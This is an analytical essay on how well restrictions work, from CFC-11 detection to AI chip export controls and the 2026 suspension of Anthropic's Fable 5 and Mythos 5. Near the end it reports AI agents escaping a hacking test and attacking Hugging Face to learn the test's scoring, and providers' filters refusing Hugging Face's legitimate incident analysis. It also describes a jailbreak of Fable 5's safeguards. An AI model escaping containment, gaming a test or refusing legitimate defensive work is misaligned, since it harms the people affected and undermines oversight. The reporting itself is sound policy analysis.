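
The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, CFC-11, was lawfully used to make insulating foam. Rich countries had to stop producing it by 1996 and the rest by 2010, with small exceptions. Each government reports its own production, but scientists can check the world total by measuring how much CFC-11 is in the air.

CFC-11 lasts for decades in the atmosphere and breaks down at a roughly known rate, so its concentration should fall predictably if nobody makes any more. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed, and calculated that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. Concentrations had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a source in the north.

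To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues took bursts of CFC-11 recorded at measuring stations in South Korea and Japan and traced them back along the winds that had carried them. In 2019 they estimated that eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Meanwhile, campaigners had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019, emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

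Companies seem to have committed the violation here, and the state either did not notice or did not stop them. Scientists took about five years to detect the extra emissions, and they could not trace all of the rise to its source because their stations cover only part of the world. But they could measure the air without China's permission, and the violation shrank within about two years of becoming public.

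### What goes with compliance

Four features seem to be associated with compliance: outsiders can detect cheating, the supply has a chokepoint, good substitutes exist, and the restricted item has little military value. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Regime | Detectability | Chokepoint | Substitutes | Military value | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Low | Weak | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Disputed | Huge secret Soviet programme |
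| Chemical | High for stockpiles, low for small amounts | Weak | Conventional weapons | Low for modern armies | Declared stocks gone, some later use |
| Nuclear | Fairly high under inspection | Strong | An ally's protection, for some | Very high | Four armed states outside the exempt five |
| CoCom | Low | Strong at first | Soviet copies of Western designs | High | Leaky, with some delay |
| Montreal Protocol | High | Moderate | Good | None | One large violation, then a reversal |

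The nuclear case shows that a ban can restrain many states even when the weapon is extremely valuable. The material for a bomb is hard to make, the plants are hard to hide, and many states that might have wanted a bomb could rely on American nuclear protection. North Korea had no nuclear-armed protector it trusted, and it accepted poverty and isolation to get its own bomb.

Being able to detect violations helps only if someone acts on what the inspectors find. OPCW members knew for years that Syria was cheating but could not make Assad stop.

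Five regimes cannot show how much each feature matters on its own. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the favourable ones tend to occur together, as they do in the Montreal Protocol. The pattern is a reasonable guide for judging a new rule, but it is not a measurement of any feature's effect.

### Giving up what nobody wanted

States may also keep these promises because they require little sacrifice. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance rates often mean only that a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway.

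Suppose 190 states join a weapons ban. Without the ban, 20 of them would have built the weapon and 170 would not. If the ban stops 5 of the 20, then 175 of the 190 states comply, a rate of 92%, but the ban has stopped only a quarter of the states that would have built the weapon. That quarter is b, the fraction of harmful use that a rule stops, and it cannot be calculated from a list of compliant states alone.

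Some of the record fits this explanation well. The United States gave up biological weapons three years before the convention. In 1985, eight years before the chemical treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The United States already had better weapons when it made both decisions.

It is fairer to compare only parties that wanted what was banned. The Soviet Union kept biological weapons for two decades under a treaty with no inspections. Most of the Chinese foam makers that used CFC-11 appear to have given it up soon after scientists traced the gas to their region. The comparison is unequal because foam makers are much easier to coerce than a superpower, but it suggests that detection can change what people do even if they still want what is banned.

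In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for the fact that states with little interest in a bomb are more likely to join. The result supports the view that the treaty restrains its members but does not prove it, because their method depends on measuring how much a government wants a weapon, which governments tend to hide.

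A promise that requires no sacrifice when a government makes it may require one later, when a neighbour arms or a new leader takes power. Inspectors already in the country can then give other states some warning. Iran's neighbours had more such warning before June 2025 than they have now.

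## Estimates and prosecutions under AI chip export controls

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Because chips are physical goods, a government has a better chance of controlling who gets them than it had with encryption software, which people could send over a phone line. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China. China, like the Soviet bloc under CoCom, has made no commitments, so the rules depend on the sellers.

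### A narrow source with a leaky supply chain

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to a chokepoint, because very few companies can design or make them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the American company Nvidia has 80–95% of the market. Nvidia relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for its best chips.

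Chinese buyers also lacked a good substitute. In mid-2025, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI as the best chip American companies could legally sell to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

Control is much weaker once the chips leave the factory. Nvidia sells mostly to companies that build servers, and the servers may then pass through several distributors and resellers. A smuggler can set up a shell company in a third country within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as the US government could on enforcing the chip rules.

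Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. A Chinese company that buys from a local dealer therefore faces an expected penalty (pF in the compliance condition) close to zero, so the controls have to work through price, delay and the risk to suppliers abroad.

### From selling chips to renting them out

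The Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, writes the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original controls of 7 October 2022, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of semiconductors. The government has changed the chip rules repeatedly since then:

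| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | The controls expand to slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to purchases in third countries for companies with Chinese headquarters |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a still weaker chip for the Chinese market, also needs a licence |
| July 2025 | The US government lifts the H20 restriction |
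| January 2026 | Officials start to judge applications to sell the much stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence to equip foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |

Two of these changes loosened the controls. The Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the government let Nvidia sell weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. The fee for the H200 was 25%, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register allow a company to ship at most half as many of a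 chip to China as it ships to US customers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

The November rule limits remote access to restricted chips. Chinese companies could use the chips without importing them by renting time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centres multiplied to meet the demand. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so rentals below that need no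 new licence.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It was due to take effect on publication, which the government had scheduled for 19 November.

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether large rentals of computing power were previously legal. In April 2026 Epoch AI described them as generally permitted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security now says its 2023 rule already prohibited them, although that rule did not expressly mention rented computing. If the bureau is right, companies that believed these rentals were legal had been violating the rule for three years.

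### How many chips smugglers moved

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The estimate breaks smuggling down into factors such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each moves in a year, uses ranges for them that fit press reports, and combines the results for two smuggling routes. For example, 70 sellers moving 2,000 chips each would supply 140,000 a year, while 40 sellers moving 500 each would supply 20,000. Reporters had found sellers of both sizes, so the range is bound to be wide.

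Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the chip listings. Applying these averages to all the listings gives roughly 98,000 chips, but many sellers did not state their stock and some listings may have been fake.

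Grunewald and Fist found that prices for smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially above American prices, and that delivery took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. Even that mark-up is smaller than the one young people paid for pistols in Chicago. But a price quoted for a few hundred chips does not show that anyone could buy 100,000 at that price.

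Epoch AI's estimate is newer and covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Because chips differ in power, it counts "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would do the same work. Its median is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate averages two calculations. One scales up known cases of chips diverted from lawful trade to account for undetected smuggling. The other, like the CNAS model, multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by sales per seller.

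The first calculation depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes the public knows of 10% to 80% of it, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases had brought 200,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

Epoch AI's list of known diversion cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of them come from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Nobody has shown that the gap is due to smuggling, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

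The sum of known cases could be higher or lower than the true total, since some allegations may be false and other smuggling has never been discovered. A third estimate, from the publication ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is well within Epoch AI's range. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI also took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS.

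### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These are four of the main cases:

| Case | Amount | Route | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
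| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Charged |
| Hao Global | $160 million | False customers in the US and third countries | Plea agreement, with others charged |
| Stanley Zheng and two others | Millions of dollars in attempted purchases | Thailand | Charged |

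The largest case concerns three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a Southeast Asian company order servers and pose as the final user, and that a shipping company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors.

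One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the charges against the others. Co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man was still a fugitive when the government announced the charges, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

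In the Lui case, prosecutors say the buyer was the Chinese government. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one alleged order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. A packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but a co-conspirator allegedly wrote soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China.

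The amounts in the table do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips in the $160 million Hao Global case, based on the plea agreement, and officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Zheng and his co-defendants tried to buy chips, so their case may have added nothing to China's supply.

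Seizures and prosecutions cannot show whether smuggling is growing. Suppose agents catch 10% of 500,000 smuggled chips one year and 30% of 200,000 the next. The number caught rises from 50,000 to 60,000, although smuggling has fallen by more than half. Prosecutions also lag behind smuggling, and charges brought in 2026 mostly concern shipments from 2024 and 2025. The CSIS think-tank report *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because investigators may miss schemes that combine several methods.

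### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are the main reason to suspect diversion. They could be in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not count.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, it inspected Megaspeed with Singapore police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over, and Singapore police opened their own investigation. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion.

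The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026. As Lau and colleagues describe, The New York Times revealed that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, who had been an executive at Megaspeed, to be an asset of Chinese intelligence and close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and was back in his job 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. China calls the spying accusation groundless.

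Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites another New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology and will usually not get one. Officials cited "significant risk" that the companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Such a finding requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, and the company denies wrongdoing.

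One of the seven companies is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, in The Business Times, cites an unnamed source who said Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them from China, it had access to them without smuggling, and the smuggling estimates would not include them.

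### The burden on lawful buyers and sellers

The broadest attempt to ration chips was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into close allies with almost unrestricted access, countries such as China and Russia with none, and a middle group that included India, Israel and Poland. Each country in the middle group had a national quota, so its companies would have had to compete with one another for chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

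The new licence requirement for five countries covers all buyers there except companies with American headquarters, which must file monthly reports. A Brazilian university would need a licence for chips that an American company in the same city could import without one. The American government says these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the prosecutions give it some grounds for suspecting Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though most buyers there may be honest.

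Data centres elsewhere must find out who owns their customers. If one will not supply this information, its supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if a data centre rents them to new customers. Katten also warns lenders to review their exposure.

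These accounts come from law firms that sell compliance advice and so have a reason to stress the difficulty. The accounts describe companies' duties, but nobody seems to have measured how many purchases companies have delayed or dropped. Overcompliance is still a clear risk, because a small data centre that cannot trace a customer's parent company may find it safer to refuse all Asian customers.

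Sellers lose business and pay for the checks. Nvidia left China out of a revenue forecast in early 2026 even though it could sell some chips there. It has also begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are. Grunewald and Fist had recommended location checks using software on the chips. Such checks could make diversion harder without requiring more documents from every honest buyer.

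### Chinese computing power and Chinese models

If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, China held roughly 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, so smuggling raised its stock by about 55%. The 9% excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and it does not show what China would have bought without the controls.

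More computing power can be converted into time. Suppose the amount behind the best models doubles every six months, and Chinese developers can use all the chips in the country equally well. Smuggling then brought them forward by

6 × log₂(1.55) ≈ 3.8 months.

With a doubling time of one year, the gain would be about 7.6 months. Better algorithms could close some of the remaining gap, so this is only a rough guide to the delay.

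Chinese companies have given mixed accounts of the shortage. In 2024, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But Grunewald and Fist also cite start-ups that found restricted chips easy to get. Both accounts could be true, since a start-up needs far fewer chips than a laboratory that trains some of the world's largest models.

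DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, on H800 chips, most of them presumably bought lawfully. Nvidia could sell these chips to China until October 2023, and they were only 10–30% less powerful than the versions sold elsewhere. Many commentators took the models' very strong performance as proof that the controls had failed. But because DeepSeek's skilled engineers had good chips, the models are little evidence of what those engineers could do without them.

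Grunewald and Fist argue that DeepSeek's models would have been even better with more powerful chips. That is likely, but nobody can observe those models. A laboratory may also fall behind for reasons other than the controls, so the quality of Chinese models does not show whether the controls worked.

Grunewald and Fist also argued in June 2025 that effective controls had not been in force long enough to have much effect. That explanation weakens each year. Laboratories have had to replace the chips they bought before October 2023, but newer models may still reflect smuggled or rented chips and lawful purchases of the H20.

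### Delay or faster substitutes

On one reading, some chips get past the controls, but the controls still delay China. Chinese developers have had to pay middlemen and use weaker or older chips, and China's stock remains small. Even Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025 is about what one American laboratory, xAI, had at the time. But American companies might have bought far more chips than Chinese ones even without controls, so China's small share does not show how much the controls have delayed it.

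The other reading is that the controls backfire by making American chips scarce and their supply unreliable, which guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and helps their products improve faster. The controls did not start China's effort to replace foreign chips, which began in 2015, but they may have made it more urgent.

Huawei's AI chip output reflects Taiwanese manufacturing as well as domestic progress. According to reports cited by Grunewald and Fist, TSMC made 2 to 3 million of the dies, or main pieces of silicon, used in Huawei's AI chips. Each finished chip uses two dies, and about a quarter of the attempts to join them fail, so that is enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Many of the supposedly Chinese substitutes therefore came from the same Taiwanese factories as Nvidia's chips. If TSMC stops supplying the dies, Chinese manufacturers will need advanced equipment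 that the United States and its allies also restrict.

Testing the perversity argument would require estimating how many chips China would have made if American ones had stayed on sale, which neither CNAS nor Epoch AI attempts. Both readings could also be right at different times, if the controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips now but lead China to make more of its own later.

Lifting the controls would slow Chinese chipmakers only if Chinese companies then bought American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted H20 imports, and it reportedly planned to limit the H200 too. That may be partly why none of the 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026, although the American conditions could also have delayed them.

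## Case reports on restricted access to AI models

Unlike chips, which can be smuggled, a hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Customers send it requests over the internet, and the provider can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. An open-weight model is much harder to restrict because its developer has published the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a copy.

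The provider of a hosted model can also enforce a rule on people who would never obey it voluntarily. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI, at first without telling the users affected. It estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that enforcing the restriction this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a direct answer to Beccaria, since a filter also restricts dishonest users unless they can get round it. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible.

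Restrictions on particular models are too new for before-and-after studies. The evidence so far is a few episodes from 2026, described mostly by people with a stake in them.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

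On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, called US officials. Its researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would do some security work its safeguards were supposed to block. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

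Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter late the following afternoon. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had cut off every customer.

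According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government may have wanted that result. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under such an order. "That's the point," Lutnick reportedly replied. If so, Americans lost access because officials wanted the model withdrawn and used a rule about foreigners to achieve it, not merely because of how Anthropic chose to comply.

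### The officials' reasons and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how they would get access, and Anthropic says it already blocked users in China.

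David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation the next day. He said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that the administration acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

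Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the examples the company had seen were minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. A source at the company told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and given it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Officials say they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the latest model, and the two accounts of the timing could both be true.

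Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had helped renegotiate the 2013 control on intrusion software, read the Amazon report and reached a similar conclusion. She wrote for Luta Security that no one could remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing software.

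These findings are good evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless, but officials could reasonably have worried about what else the same method might make possible. thezvi, who thinks the directive was a serious mistake, suggests testing whether the bypass lets Fable 5 find a flaw in unpatched software and build a working attack, using cases where Mythos had done so but weaker models could not. That would be a better test than checking whether weaker models could repeat the Amazon results.

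Other possible motives are harder to assess. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the directive to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass, and thezvi cites a later report in The Verge that the suspicion arose from confusion with a brief incident weeks earlier. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the directive.

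### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by that evening, including security researchers and executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and the number later passed 100. The signatories wrote that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it.

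The letter also described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. These two arguments are in tension. If GPT-5.5 or Kimi could do the same work, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable, but defenders could also have switched to those models.

The defenders' case is stronger for Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn evidence of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Glasswing partners had no equal substitute, and they lost access to Mythos 5 even though Amazon's bypass concerned Fable 5. But a hostile government would also want Mythos 5 most, so restricting it had a clearer purpose.

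### Who got the models back, and on what terms

The government restored access in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions approved |
| 1 July | General public, with a stricter filter | US institutions, with other partners still waiting |

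The institutions approved on 26 June included large companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use Mythos 5, but foreign companies and governments could not. Britain had already asked for an exemption, according to press reports quoted by thezvi, and an American official called the idea "completely illogical".

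Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list was in effect a licence for the institutions on it. This worked much faster than the licensing of psilocybin research, but an organisation left off the list had no application process to follow.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

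Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the company is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the filter raised a, the fraction of lawful use that a restriction stops, but barely changed b, the fraction of malicious use that it stops.

Anthropic kept coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, even after the controls ended. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios in June that the result would be "a de-facto licensing regime", and the continued coordination supports that prediction.

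### Whether access is an export

The directive may also have exceeded the government's powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on one power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and another that covers goods at risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm thought there was a factual basis for concern about diversion but knew of no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners worldwide.

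Someone who uses a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

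The government's best argument is probably that access could give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a very large number of another's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that under the export rules, showing a foreigner a program's object code, the form that computers run, does not count as exporting its source code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

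### What the suspension can and cannot show

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, to fraudsters and hospitals alike. For the restricted models themselves, a and b were both 100%, so compliance was equal. No ban on guns, drugs or encryption came close to this. It was possible because each customer depended on one company, which could switch the model off in an evening.

Attackers' remaining capabilities depended on which other models they could use, and there is no measurement of those capabilities in this case. Nobody has reported an attack that the suspension prevented, but few people would expect such a report in 18 days. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that defenders left unrepaired while they waited, either. Both B, the harm prevented, and D, the extra harm to people who could not defend themselves, are therefore unknown.

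The suspension also gave customers a reason to find other suppliers. Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and installing open-weight models. Some European legislators called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own AI. The suspension could therefore backfire, as critics expect chip controls to do. But Stamos was campaigning against the directive and gave no figures, and a contract signed in June may expire without being used.

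### Hugging Face's refused requests

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found in July that an intruder had broken into its systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset and spread over a weekend to several internal computer clusters. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, conducted the entire attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate an attack, working from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attackers had left. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

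Anthropic's description of its filters helps explain why a provider might refuse such work. The filters block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which might come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A victim investigating an attack has to submit the same material that makes a request look dangerous. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models had refused.

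Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem" because the attacker was bound by no usage policy, while the company could not get help from the first models it tried. At the time, Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was, and many readers could easily have taken the episode as a case of outlaws having better tools than their victims.

On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. They had broken out of a test of hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

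The attackers' models came from a lawful developer with more access to its own systems than any customer has, so this was not a case of a criminal keeping a tool that the law denied to honest people. Stricter rules for customers would not have stopped the attack, but better isolation of the test might have. Hugging Face described a real imbalance, but it was between an AI developer and the public. It was more like the state's exemption from a gun law than a criminal's evasion of one.

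The refusals remain good evidence for Claim 1, that lawful users lose something of value. The loss in this case was small because Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run another model. A hospital or a small business might have neither. Hugging Face's business also depends on a community built around open models, which gives it some reason to credit an open model with solving the problem.

Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens. By running a model on its own computers, Hugging Face also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving them.

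One refused investigation cannot show how often this happens. If providers published how many requests from known security teams they blocked and how many they restored on appeal, outsiders could begin to estimate a.

### Staged access

Some developers now release their strongest hacking capabilities in stages, starting with organisations they trust and widening access as safeguards improve or defenders fix the most serious flaws. People without access can also benefit. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a widely used web browser and the browser's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer.

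The case for giving defenders access first depends on timing. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, describes a "limited window" before AI-assisted attacks become far more common and sophisticated. A head start is most useful if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later.

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some partners are foreign, though they had to wait longer than the American ones to get Mythos 5 back. A company with important software and a known security team has a good chance of qualifying for such a programme. An independent researcher, a town council or a small company in a poor country has a much smaller chance, although their systems may be easier to break into. They benefit when the partners repair shared software, but nobody is checking the programs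 that the partners don't use.

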